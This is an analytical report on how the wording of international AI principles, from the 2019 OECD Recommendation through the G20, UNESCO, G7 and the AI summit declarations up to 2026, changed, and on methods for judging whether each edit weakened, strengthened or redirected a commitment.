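# How the wording of international AI principles changed between 2019 and 2026, and what the changes affected

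## Which texts restate the shared AI principles, and how are they connected?

International AI principles are short statements by governments on how people and organisations should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first of these in May 2019. Over the next seven years, the G20, UNESCO, the G7 and the governments at four AI summits issued texts on many of the same topics, including fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. A restatement is a later text that repeats, adapts or replaces principles from an earlier one. The wording changes from one restatement to the next, sometimes by a single spelling and sometimes by a whole topic. Wording drift is the accumulated change.

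### The texts in order

The first of these texts is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, academia and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out the principles, and ministers adopted the finished text on 22 May 2019. A country that formally accepts the Recommendation is called an adherent, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. In *AI at the OECD*, the OECD's Andrew Wyckoff (2019) counted 42 initial adherents, made up of the 36 OECD members of the time and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. After the revision of May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the European Union, according to the OECD's AI policy site post *Evolving with innovation*. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, becoming one of ten adherents from outside the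 OECD, according to the Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025).

The Recommendation has two parts. The second contains five policy recommendations for governments, on matters such as research funding and job training. The first contains the five "values-based" principles that later texts repeat:

- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet.
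- **Rule of law, human rights and democratic values (fairness and privacy among them).** Those who build and run AI systems should respect these values and put safeguards in place to protect them.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and should have enough information to understand and challenge what it produces.
- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, without unreasonable risk.
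- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

"AI actors" is the OECD's term for everyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it. Most clauses in the first part are addressed to AI actors rather than governments.

The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. In May 2024 it changed the principles themselves. For example, it renamed the second principle, previously called "human-centred values and fairness", and moved the clauses on traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. Because "the OECD principles" can mean the wording from before or after May 2024, a comparison has to establish which version a later text drew on.

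The G20, then a forum of 19 large economies and the European Union, took up the principles within three weeks. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached an annex called the G20 AI Principles to their statement. The ministers said the annex was "drawn from the OECD Recommendation on AI", and they supported its five principles but only took note of its policy recommendations (G20, 2019). The annex extended the OECD's wording to six countries that had not signed up to it at the OECD: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

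UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, wrote its own list of values and principles in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), welcomed it as the first truly global framework on AI, since all 193 member states had adopted it. A flyer for the Recommendation sets out four values, such as "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies", followed by principles that begin with "proportionality and do no harm". Safety, fairness and privacy reappear under UNESCO's own headings. Unlike the OECD's text, the Recommendation also states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance.

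By 2023 general-purpose chatbots had changed what governments worried about, and the next texts were aimed more narrowly at organizations developing advanced AI. The G7, seven large advanced economies that meet with the European Union, had started a "Hiroshima process" on AI under Japan's presidency. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October, the G7 leaders welcomed two documents. One is a list of eleven principles, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. The other is the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is based on those principles. The G7 called the principles a "living document" that builds on the OECD's. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also describes the Hiroshima documents as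 open to review and updating as the technology changes.

Two days after the G7 statement, the United Kingdom opened the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The declaration mainly addresses frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

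At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration on 21 May 2024. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement with much more detail on severe risks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduced both texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

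Any signatory count for the last two summits should be dated. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy of the February 2025 Paris statement that lists 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CNW (2025), a Canadian newswire, carried that release on 12 February, the day after the summit closed. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, an undated news report, gives a count of 64. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

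Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The Indian broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) put the total at 88 countries and organisations on 21 February 2026. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put it at 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from between the other two counts.

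The table sets the texts side by side. The addressee is whoever should act under a text's clauses.

| Date | Text | Endorsers | Main addressee | Legal status | Earlier text it cites or copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019; revised 8 Nov 2023 and 3 May 2024 | OECD Recommendation | 42 countries (June 2019); 47 jurisdictions (after the May 2024 revision) | AI actors; adherent governments | Not legally binding; a political commitment | None; first in the line |
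| 8–9 June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 members | AI actors; governments | Non-binding | Copies the 2019 OECD text |
| 23 Nov 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation | 193 member states | Mainly states | Voluntary | Own list; shares vocabulary with the OECD's |
| 30 Oct 2023 | G7 Hiroshima principles and code | Seven countries and the EU | Organisations developing advanced AI | Voluntary guidance | Cites the OECD principles |
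| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand added 23 Oct 2024 | Signatory governments; frontier AI developers | Political declaration | Names no earlier principles text |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Signatory governments | Political declaration | Cites Bletchley, the Hiroshima code and the revised OECD principles |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Signatory governments; AI developers | Political declaration | Cites Bletchley |
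| 10–11 Feb 2025 | Paris statement | 60 (12 Feb 2025); 64 (undated report) | Signatories | Political declaration | Cites UNESCO, OECD, G7 and G20 work, Bletchley and Seoul |
| 18–19 Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 88 (21 Feb 2026); 91 (24 Feb 2026) | Participants; few clauses name who should act | Non-binding | Names no earlier summit or principles text |

### What a non-binding text commits a country to

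All of these texts are soft law, meaning international commitments that carry a political expectation but no legal obligation. An OECD Decision legally binds every member that did not abstain, whereas a Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a "political commitment" with "an expectation that Adherents will do their best to implement" the principles.

That is a real expectation but a loose one, because "do their best" leaves each government to judge its own effort, and a government that does little breaks no law. In *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD presents this looseness as a strength because countries can fit the principles to their own legal systems at a manageable pace. It may be a strength, but it also makes compliance hard to check, since a country that may tailor the principles as it likes can describe almost any AI policy as implementation.

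The OECD text has a follow-up clause, a provision for reporting on, reviewing or checking whether governments keep a commitment. An OECD committee must report on implementation within five years of the latest revision and at least every ten years after that. The first such report, in 2024, concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. This is weak evidence about what governments did, because the OECD was assessing a text it promotes. None of the summit texts contains a standing duty of this kind.

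None of the other texts is more binding than the OECD's. The G20 ministers' statement includes the word "non-binding". *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (IPS, 2021) reported that states can apply the UNESCO text on a "voluntary" basis, and that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for the surveillance that the text rejects. The Hiroshima documents are also odd in that the governments that issued them mostly ask companies and laboratories, which did not agree the text, to do the testing and reporting. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) called the declaration nonbinding, and the declaration describes nearly every initiative it mentions as "voluntary".

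### Copied sentences and shared words

The G20's first principle is identical, word for word, to the 2019 OECD version that Digital Watch reproduces in *OECD Recommendation on artificial intelligence*. In the opening paragraph of the second principle, the only change is from "internationally recognised labour rights" to "internationally recognized labor rights". The G20 text follows the OECD text so closely that any difference larger than a spelling is a deliberate edit. Not every difference among the other texts can be read that way.

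Because the annex follows the OECD text so closely, it preserves the 2019 wording, including phrases that the OECD replaced in 2024. The OECD made most of the changes that now separate the two texts, but a reader who compared only the current versions would attribute them to the wrong body.

The G7's Hiroshima principles are a new list, but their drafters reused some OECD phrases. Where the OECD asks for traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", the G7 asks for it "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions made during system development". A clause-by-clause comparison is fair for passages like this one, but not for the G7's clauses on watermarking or on protecting model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned), which have no counterpart in the OECD text.

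The summit texts are even further from the OECD principles. The Bletchley Declaration lists "transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability" among the issues that governments need to address. These are recognisably OECD terms, but the declaration does not reproduce the principles behind them. The Paris statement acknowledges UNESCO, OECD, G7 and G20 work in a single sentence and then sets out its own priorities. The host organised the New Delhi declaration around seven themes, which it called chakras, and mentioned existing initiatives only in general terms. The drafters may have started afresh with other subjects in mind, so a Bletchley topic missing from the New Delhi text was not necessarily removed.

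The signatories changed too. Brazil, China and Ireland were at Bletchley but are not on the Seoul ministerial list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new on it. According to the published lists, only 19 countries and the European Union signed a text at all four summits, if New Zealand's late accession to Bletchley counts. China is not among them because it did not sign in Seoul, nor are the United States and the United Kingdom, which did not sign in Paris. A softer phrase in one declaration might therefore mean that governments changed their minds, or only that different governments signed it.

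The summit texts are still useful for comparison, but these limits raise the standard of proof. A difference counts for more when the later text refers to the earlier one. For example, the Seoul ministers wrote that they were "reaffirming" developers' responsibility for safety, so the Bletchley wording is a reasonable baseline for that clause. A difference also counts for more when the same governments signed both texts, or when the later text drops a topic that the host had every reason to include.

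The edits raise two questions. Did they weaken the commitments on safety, accountability and human oversight, strengthen them, or redirect them to somebody else? And do the edits predict national practice, meaning the laws, binding orders, institutions, funding and enforcement that a country puts in place?

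## How can one tell whether an edit weakened a commitment?

An edit can strengthen one part of a clause while weakening another, so it is safer to check each part separately than to judge the edit by the changed word alone. "Commit" sounds tougher than "encourage", and "harmful" sounds more serious than "inappropriate", but a clause that gains the stronger word may still be weakened elsewhere.

### Five parts of a clause

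The table uses an invented clause, "Developers should test their models before release and report the results to a regulator." Each row weakens the clause by changing one part of it.

| Part | What to ask | A weakening edit |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Who should act? | "Models should be tested before release…" |
| Operative verb | How strongly does the clause ask? | "Developers are encouraged to test…" |
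| Object | What should they do, and to what? | "Developers should test their largest models…" |
| Qualifiers | When does the clause not apply? | "Where feasible, developers should test…" |
| Follow-up clause | Who finds out whether they did it? | "Developers should test their models before release." |

The comparison can end in one of four verdicts:

- **Weakened:** the clause asks the same addressee for less, asks more softly, allows a new exception or drops a check, and gains nothing in exchange.
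- **Strengthened:** the reverse.
- **Redirected:** the clause asks somebody else to act, or asks the same addressee for something different, so that neither version is plainly more demanding.
- **Merely relocated:** the wording moves to another heading and all five parts stay as they were. The OECD's transfer of risk management from safety to accountability in 2024 was only partly this, because the OECD also expanded the text.

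A fairly mechanical check works for edits to objects and qualifiers. If everyone who satisfied the old version would also satisfy the new one, but not the other way round, the edit weakened the clause. If some conduct would satisfy only the old version and other conduct only the new one, the edit redirected it. The check doesn't work for verbs, because "should test" and "are encouraged to test" describe the same conduct. When an edit softens the verb but widens the object, the two changes can't be measured on a common scale, so an accurate assessment includes both.

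### Obligation, precision and delegation

The five parts overlap with an older scheme from political science. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Snidal and colleagues, 2000) describes international rules along three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority outside parties, such as courts or international agencies, have to interpret and apply it. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests was binding and quite precise but delegated almost no authority, while the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

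Operative verbs and qualifiers mostly affect obligation, and they can soften even a binding treaty. For example, the International Monetary Fund's articles require members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies, and the 1994 climate convention lets each country first consider its own development priorities. The addressee and the object mostly affect precision. A follow-up clause is a modest form of delegation.

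The obligation scale fits AI principles only loosely. All the AI texts sit near the bottom, where Abbott and colleagues put "recommendations and guidelines". Most wording drift in AI principles is between terms such as "should" and "encourage" in texts that bind nobody, and the scale is of little use for distinguishing these terms.

The scheme also deliberately leaves out how demanding a rule is. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean ten miles per hour less than usual. A precise limit of 55 would slow them down less than that vague instruction. The OECD's follow-up clause may be a similar case. Before the 2024 revision, the OECD said its committee had to report five years after adoption "and regularly thereafter". The current ten-year limit is more precise, but "regularly" arguably did not allow so long a gap.

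Still, vague wording usually favours the governments and companies that a rule addresses. Where no court or agency interprets the rule, they decide for themselves what it means, so a phrase like "as appropriate" gives them more discretion than it would in a domestic statute.

### "Inappropriate bias" and "harmful bias"

Recommendation 2.1(b) is in the second part of the OECD text, which contains policy recommendations for governments. In 2019 the OECD asked governments to consider public investment, and encourage private investment, in open datasets so that AI research would have an environment "free of inappropriate bias". In 2024 it changed that phrase to "free of harmful bias" and added open-source tools to the recommended investments, but left the rest of the clause unchanged.

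**Addressee.** Governments, in both versions.

In both versions, the operative verbs are "should consider" for public money and "encourage" for private money. Both are weak. A government that considered public investment and decided against it would still have complied with that part of the clause.

The **object** of the commitment changed in two ways. Adding open-source tools widened it. The effect of replacing "inappropriate" bias with "harmful" bias is less clear, because each adjective covers some cases that the other misses. "Harmful" seems to require an injury to somebody, so it may leave out a dataset that under-represents a group but has not yet hurt anyone. A government could have called that bias inappropriate. But "inappropriate" implies that some bias is appropriate. Suppose a lender's model turns down more applicants from one region, and the regulator accepts this because default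 rates there are higher. The regulator might call the bias appropriate, while the rejected applicants could still call it harmful.

**Qualifiers.** Neither version contains "as appropriate", "where feasible" or anything similar.

**Follow-up clause.** Neither version has one of its own, only the reporting duty that covers the whole Recommendation.

So the edit slightly strengthened the clause by adding open-source tools, and slightly redirected it by changing which biases count. The second judgment is tentative, because the OECD's published list of aims for the 2024 revision doesn't mention bias. The drafters may only have wanted consistent terms, since they also changed "bias" to "harmful bias" in the list of risks that AI actors should manage. That change looks more like a narrowing, because "bias" alone covers every kind. One can tell these two effects of adding "harmful" apart only by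 comparing each clause with its 2019 wording.

A word-overlap score for the two versions of 2.1(b) is easy to compute. Count the distinct words that both versions contain, and divide by the number of distinct words that appear in either:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words in both}}{\text{words in either}} = \frac{35}{39} \approx 0.90$$

The score correctly indicates that the OECD edited an old clause rather than writing a new one, but it cannot show the direction in which the meaning changed, because the formula gives the same result whichever version came first. If the OECD had started with "harmful" and changed it to "inappropriate", the score would still be 0.90. Replacing "should" with "must" in the 2019 clause would give an overlap with the original of 35/37, or about 0.95, and so would replacing it with "may".

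More sophisticated measures have a similar problem. Many programs convert each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is supposed to represent its meaning, and compare two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about research grants produced a similarity of 0.96. Negating the sentence produced 0.98, so a contradiction was rated closer to the original than a harmless rewording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces this to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which rests mainly on topic and ignores negation. Two clauses about bias in AI research will therefore score high even if they set out different actions for governments.

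### What copying measures can show

Overlap scores are much better for finding out who copied from whom. Allee and Elsig (2015), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, compared 211 trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. They used software to find runs of at least five consecutive words that a new agreement shared with each existing one, which took 22,351 comparisons. The median agreement took 69% of its text from a single existing agreement, and two took 99%. The figures depend somewhat on the definition of a match. Average overlap rose by 7 percentage points when Allee and Elsig accepted runs of three words, and fell by 10 when they required a whole matching sentence.

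They also found an agreement between Canada and Peru with annexes that list the "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time, and somebody had apparently pasted in the wrong text. Similarly, a government that repeats a strong clause in AI principles word for word may have endorsed it after careful thought, or may hardly have read it.

Wolfgang Alschner and Dmitriy Skougarevskiy applied a similar method to investment treaties, which they described in *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (2016), a note for IISD, a research institute on sustainable development. They cut each treaty into five-character pieces and measured how many pieces a pair of treaties shared. The investment chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, overlapped by 81% with a 2006 agreement between the United States and Colombia. They then repeated the measurement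 article by article to locate the differences. The negotiators had copied the article on national treatment almost verbatim but made important changes to the one on the minimum standard of treatment.

Such scores seem most useful for AI principles as a way to find the clauses that need close reading. They are harder to interpret than scores for treaties, though. Alschner and Skougarevskiy consider the raw score for one pair of treaties uninformative and get their results by comparing scores across a collection of 1,628 treaties, whereas there are only about ten international AI texts. They also assume that negotiators rarely vary a legal term for style, so a new word probably has a new meaning. That assumption fits the G20's copy much better than the summit declarations.

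Scores for single clauses are also sensitive to small changes in wording. *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements* (Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal) compares two American labour clauses that are almost the same. In both, the parties "shall strive to ensure" that the law protects certain labour rights, and the main difference is a cross-reference to another provision. The pair scored only 0.65, because the method counts five-word sequences and one changed word can alter five of them. A simple version of the same calculation gives about 0.75 for recommendation 2.1(b), compared with 0.90 when single words are counted. Both numbers are valid, but anyone who quotes one should also explain how they counted.

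### Five language models as readers

Overlap scores cannot show which of two clauses is stronger, but a language model can at least attempt to judge this. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) tested a slightly different use of models, comparing their ratings of how similar two policy documents are to see whether the ratings agreed.

The three researchers, from the Japan AI Safety Institute, chose ten public documents. They paired the research agenda of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute with each of the other nine, which included an OECD report, South Korea's AI law and two White House documents. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the activities that each document describes and sorted them into 15 categories, such as safety evaluation or information sharing. Five other models then scored the similarity of each pair in each category from 0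 ("mostly different") to 5 ("nearly identical"), producing 675 scores in all.

Average scores were comparatively high for safety science and international cooperation. They were consistently low for content authentication, which covers techniques such as watermarking, and the models' scores also varied widely in that category. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 gave especially different scores, and Nemotron's tended to differ from the rest. All five models received the same instructions and extracted activities, so the choice of model alone changed the scores.

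Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the pairs by hand. They mostly agreed, but for international cooperation in one pair they gave scores of 4, 5 and 2. The models' scores differed from the experts' by 1 to 2 points on average. On this scale 2 means "limited overlap" and 4 means "largely aligned", so an error of that size can change the conclusion. The true gap might be larger, because the experts worked from activities and summaries that models had prepared, and any mistakes in those would have affected both sets of scores.

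For studying changes in wording, the scoring rule is a bigger problem than the disagreement. A category gets 0 whenever either document has no activity in it, so a government that reverses a commitment and one that doesn't mention it can get the same score. A high score also doesn't show that a commitment is strong. The experts' median score for international cooperation was 1 when they compared the British agenda with the 2023 US executive order on AI, and 4 when they compared it with the Trump administration's 2025 action plan. The higher score shows that the plan resembled the agenda more on that topic, but not whether it committed the United States to more.

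None of the five models was among the strongest available by late 2026, and newer ones may well come closer to the experts' scores. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models and having people review the drafts. Their system also writes a short comparison for each category, which can note a difference in strength. These comparisons are closer to what the five-part test needs, but the experts' scores were used to check only the numbers, not the comparisons.

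### Why word counts mislead

The simplest automated method is to count how often a text mentions words such as "safety" or "accountability". In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) searched 27 early sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other organisations for keywords on ten topics. When they added words with similar meanings, they found significantly more topics in the same documents, because some topics that had seemed absent were only worded differently. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI policy documents, where comparing meaning showed overlap between policy areas that each area's distinctive keywords did not.

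Word counts can make an old topic look new. The OECD added the phrase "environmental sustainability" to its first principle in 2024, but the 2019 version already mentioned "protecting natural environments". Counts can also group different topics under one word. Zeng and colleagues found that "race" referred to an arms race in one document and to racial discrimination in another.

Word counts also depend on a text's length and purpose. Counting mentions per thousand words corrects for length. No similar correction exists for purpose, so anyone interpreting word counts for the New Delhi declaration needs to consider its host's different themes.

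A change as small as "inappropriate" to "harmful" could also easily disappear in translation, or look larger than it was. The OECD's only official versions are in English and French, and UNESCO and the summit hosts work with governments that will read the texts in many other languages. Peacock and colleagues left out trade agreements with no English version because copying is hard to detect across languages. Even within one country's treaties, similarity scores can differ by language. On a scale where 0 means identical, Alschner and Skougarevskiy got an average distance of 0.59 for France's seven English-language investment treaties and 0.37 for its 92 French-language ones, though the treaties themselves may account for some of that gap. Semitsu and colleagues ran their whole comparison in Japanese, although many of the documents were in English.

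## What changed when the G20 took over the OECD principles?

The G20's annex (2019) repeats the OECD's principles and policy recommendations almost word for word. The drafters kept the recommendation that governments work together "in the OECD and other global and regional fora", though several G20 members did not belong to the OECD. They changed the surrounding text, which sets out who accepts the principles and recommendations, how firmly they commit to them, and who checks progress.

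Six of the G20's 19 countries had not adhered to the OECD Recommendation: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The European Union was missing from the OECD's early list of adherents but joined later. The annex removed none of the other thirteen countries' commitments, because the Recommendation still applied to them. The six non-adherents were endorsing this wording for the first time, and on easier terms.

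### What the G20 left out

The OECD placed its clauses within eight numbered points that define terms and ask particular people to act. The G20 replaced all eight points with one sentence.

| OECD text, May 2019 | G20 annex, June 2019 |
|---|---|
| Defines "AI system", "AI system lifecycle", "AI knowledge", "AI actors" and "stakeholders" | Uses all five terms without defining them |
| Recommends that adherents "promote and implement" the principles (Section 1) | The G20 "supports" them |
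| Calls on all AI actors to promote and implement the principles | No equivalent |
| Recommends that adherents implement the policy recommendations (Section 2) | The G20 "takes note of" them |
| Instructs a committee to write practical guidance, monitor implementation and report | No equivalent |

The most important missing definition is that of "AI actors", because most clauses in the principles set out what AI actors should do. Under the G20 annex alone, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model could argue that only the vendor is an AI actor, whereas the OECD's definition covers both. A government can use the OECD's definition, but the annex does not call for this.

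The closest thing to a follow-up clause left in the G20 text is recommendation 2.5(d), under which governments should gather evidence on progress in implementing the principles. It names no body, deadline or report, and it is in the section that the G20 only took note of. The OECD, by contrast, had given its committee until the end of 2019 to report on progress with practical guidance.

The G20 ministers also replaced the OECD's request that governments pay special attention to small and medium-sized firms when carrying out the recommendations. They asked instead for special attention to international cooperation, developing countries and underrepresented populations.

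The annex is weaker than the Recommendation on three of the five parts of a clause. The addressee is vaguer, the verb introducing the clauses is softer, and the follow-up clause is missing. The objects and qualifiers inside the clauses are the same.

### What "takes note of" conveys

In diplomatic texts, "welcome" expresses more approval than "take note of," which records that a document exists without approving or rejecting it. A government that dislikes a document, or has no view on it, can therefore still join a consensus to "take note of" it.

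The G20's 2025 texts differ in how they treat a UNESCO facility that helps countries write AI policies. The *Chair's Statement* (2025) from an AI task force meeting in Cape Town reports that the meeting "welcomed" the facility, which could support policies that "respect human rights". In their text from Johannesburg two months later, the G20 leaders only "note" the facility, without mentioning human rights. They "welcome" an AI initiative for Africa in the next paragraph, so the weaker verb was probably deliberate.

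In the 2019 annex, the G20's governments supported Section 1 but only took note of Section 2, which would have placed more demands on them. All twelve clauses in Section 2 begin with the word "Governments". No clause in Section 1 names governments, and the actions it lists are mostly for others, although a government that runs an AI system is also an AI actor. In their own statement, the ministers called Section 2 "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

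The ministers did not explain the split. The reference to working together in the OECD may have bothered non-members, but it can't have been much of an obstacle, because the G20 supported the same clause a year later.

The G20 supported only Section 1 of its copy of the OECD principles, but later readers often missed this. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, described a fair transition for workers as "endorsed by the G20 AI Principles", though that clause is in Section 2. CEBRI's *São Luís Declaration* (2024), a text by civil society and other groups that advise the G20, refers to "the G20's adoption of the OECD's AI Principles", though the G20 did not adopt the OECD's text itself.

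The leaders' wording may have encouraged this. In late June 2019, at their summit in Osaka, the leaders promised to put people at the centre of their approach to AI and welcomed all of the principles, which they described as "non-binding". The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that lists the commitments in summit texts, put the clause about the principles in square brackets, apparently because it counted only the first part as a commitment.

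### The partial reversal in Riyadh

In 2020, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the G20 restored some of what it had left out. Saudi Arabia became an OECD adherent five years later. On 22 July, the G20's digital ministers (2020) declared their support for the G20 AI Principles, named both sections, and wrote that they "each commit to advance" the principles "in accordance with national priorities".

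Replacing "takes note of" with "support" strengthened Section 2. The promise to advance the principles was also new, and the word "each" made clear that it applied to every government. But the ministers added a broad qualifier, absent from the annex, that let each government follow its own priorities. A government that ranked worker retraining low could ignore the clause on fair transitions and still keep its promise. "Advance" is also weaker than the OECD's "implement", and the ministers did not bring back the definitions or create a reporting duty.

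The G20 attached a list of policy examples "as a first step", which is probably the closest it came to the OECD's monitoring. With the OECD's support, the Saudi presidency asked countries to pick policies that aimed to advance the principles or had that effect. The list groups their answers by principle and then by general type. Under safety, for instance, it includes research into practical tools and guidelines for governments that use AI.

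The list shows that countries were active, but it is weak evidence that they followed the principles, because they chose what to submit and few of the policies had existed long enough to evaluate. The ministers only noted the list, which warns that including a policy "does not imply endorsement". The next step, in Trieste in August 2021, was narrower: the G20's digital ministers (2021) attached examples of how to help small firms and start-ups adopt AI.

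### From "reaffirm" to "acknowledge"

At their 2023 summit in New Delhi, G20 leaders reaffirmed "our commitment to G20 AI Principles (2019)", as quoted in Digital Watch's *G20 New Delhi Declaration, main takeaways*. This slightly overstated their earlier position, because in Osaka the leaders had only welcomed the principles, and the digital ministers later committed to advance them. The date in brackets also ties the reference to the 2019 wording.

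In New Delhi, the G20 leaders promised to "pursue" a pro-innovation approach to regulation that "takes into account" the risks of AI. A year later in Rio de Janeiro, they promised only to "seek to promote" such an approach, but said it should "limit risks". The second commitment was weaker, but limiting risks is more demanding than taking them into account, so neither version is clearly stronger.

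The Rio declaration also lists many topics that "must be addressed", including safety, accountability and human oversight. "Must" is stronger than the OECD's "should", but the sentence doesn't specify who must address them, so no particular government or company has failed if nobody does.

In November 2025 the Johannesburg leaders repeated that sentence word for word but changed the text around it. They dropped the Rio leaders' reaffirmation of UNESCO's Recommendation. They also replaced a promise of further discussions "on international governance for AI" with a promise of further discussions to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and mitigate its risks. Governments can keep the new promise without discussing international rules.

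The Johannesburg text is poor evidence of US views. The Free Press Journal's *G20 Summit 2025* (2025) reported that the leaders present adopted it by consensus "despite US attempts to stop it".

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. The US Department of State's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) included "limiting regulatory burdens" in the first of three themes. In September 2026, the G20's innovation ministers (2026) met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued three "Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies". Under these principles, governments should invest in research, speed up the route from testing to market, and rely on existing sector-specific rules where appropriate.

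All three are advice to governments, so they overlap with Section 2 of the 2019 annex and hardly at all with the five principles in Section 1. The emphasis differs even from Section 2, where the annex recommends that governments review and adapt their rules for AI, whereas the Carolina Principles would limit new rules to issues that existing frameworks cannot address.

The Chapel Hill ministers also repeatedly called for "secure and trustworthy" AI, leaving out the word "safe" from the Rio and Johannesburg leaders' phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". They did not mention human oversight, perhaps because they were mostly writing about public services, skills, intellectual property and supply chains. That focus doesn't explain the omission of "safe" very well, because public services such as hospitals and tax offices need safe systems too.

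Press reports made the G20 statement sound more opposed to regulation than it is. Adnkronos' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported a call for countries to avoid regulations that would hinder innovation. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) described support for rules based on demonstrated harms. The statement contains neither the call nor the support for such rules, and TechRepublic's description is closer to what Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the meeting.

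TechRepublic reported that all 20 members had signed on, but the statement is from the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". The South Asian Herald did not list South Africa among the participants at the presidency's first meeting, so its ministers may not have been in Chapel Hill.

| Date | G20 text | Verb applied to the G20 AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Annex | "supports" Section 1, "takes note of" Section 2 |
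| June 2019 | Osaka leaders | "welcome" |
| July 2020 | Riyadh digital ministers | "support" both sections, "commit to advance" |
| September 2023 | New Delhi leaders | "reaffirm our commitment to" |
| November 2024 | Rio leaders | "reaffirm" |
| September 2025 | Cape Town chair's statement | "acknowledged" |
| November 2025 | Johannesburg leaders | "reaffirm" |
| September 2026 | Chapel Hill innovation ministers | "acknowledge" |

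"Acknowledge" is close to "take note of", so the Chapel Hill wording looks weaker than "reaffirm". The change may not last, since the Cape Town chair used the same verb in 2025 and the leaders went back to "reaffirm" two months later. The next leaders' meeting will be a better test of whether it lasts, and the G20 Research Group's *2026 Miami Summit* (2025) gives its dates as 14 and 15 December 2026.

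### The annex keeps its 2019 wording

In September 2024, four months after the OECD revised its principles, the G20's digital ministers (2024) met in Maceió, Brazil, and reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles without mentioning the revision. They almost certainly knew about it, since the OECD was one of three organisations that contributed to their work that year.

The ministers addressed information integrity, one of the OECD's new topics, in their own words. They wanted AI that personalises, moderates or generates content to be auditable and subject to human oversight, and they suggested that provenance mechanisms could help people identify AI-generated material. In its new clause, the OECD asks for "mechanisms", "where technically feasible", but doesn't specify them.

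The later texts from Rio, Cape Town, Johannesburg and Chapel Hill don't mention the revision either, and none of them amends the annex. Although the G20 drew its principles from the OECD's, they probably don't change automatically when the OECD revises its own. The annex has its own complete text, and the Cape Town chair's statement refers to the principles as "adopted in 2019".

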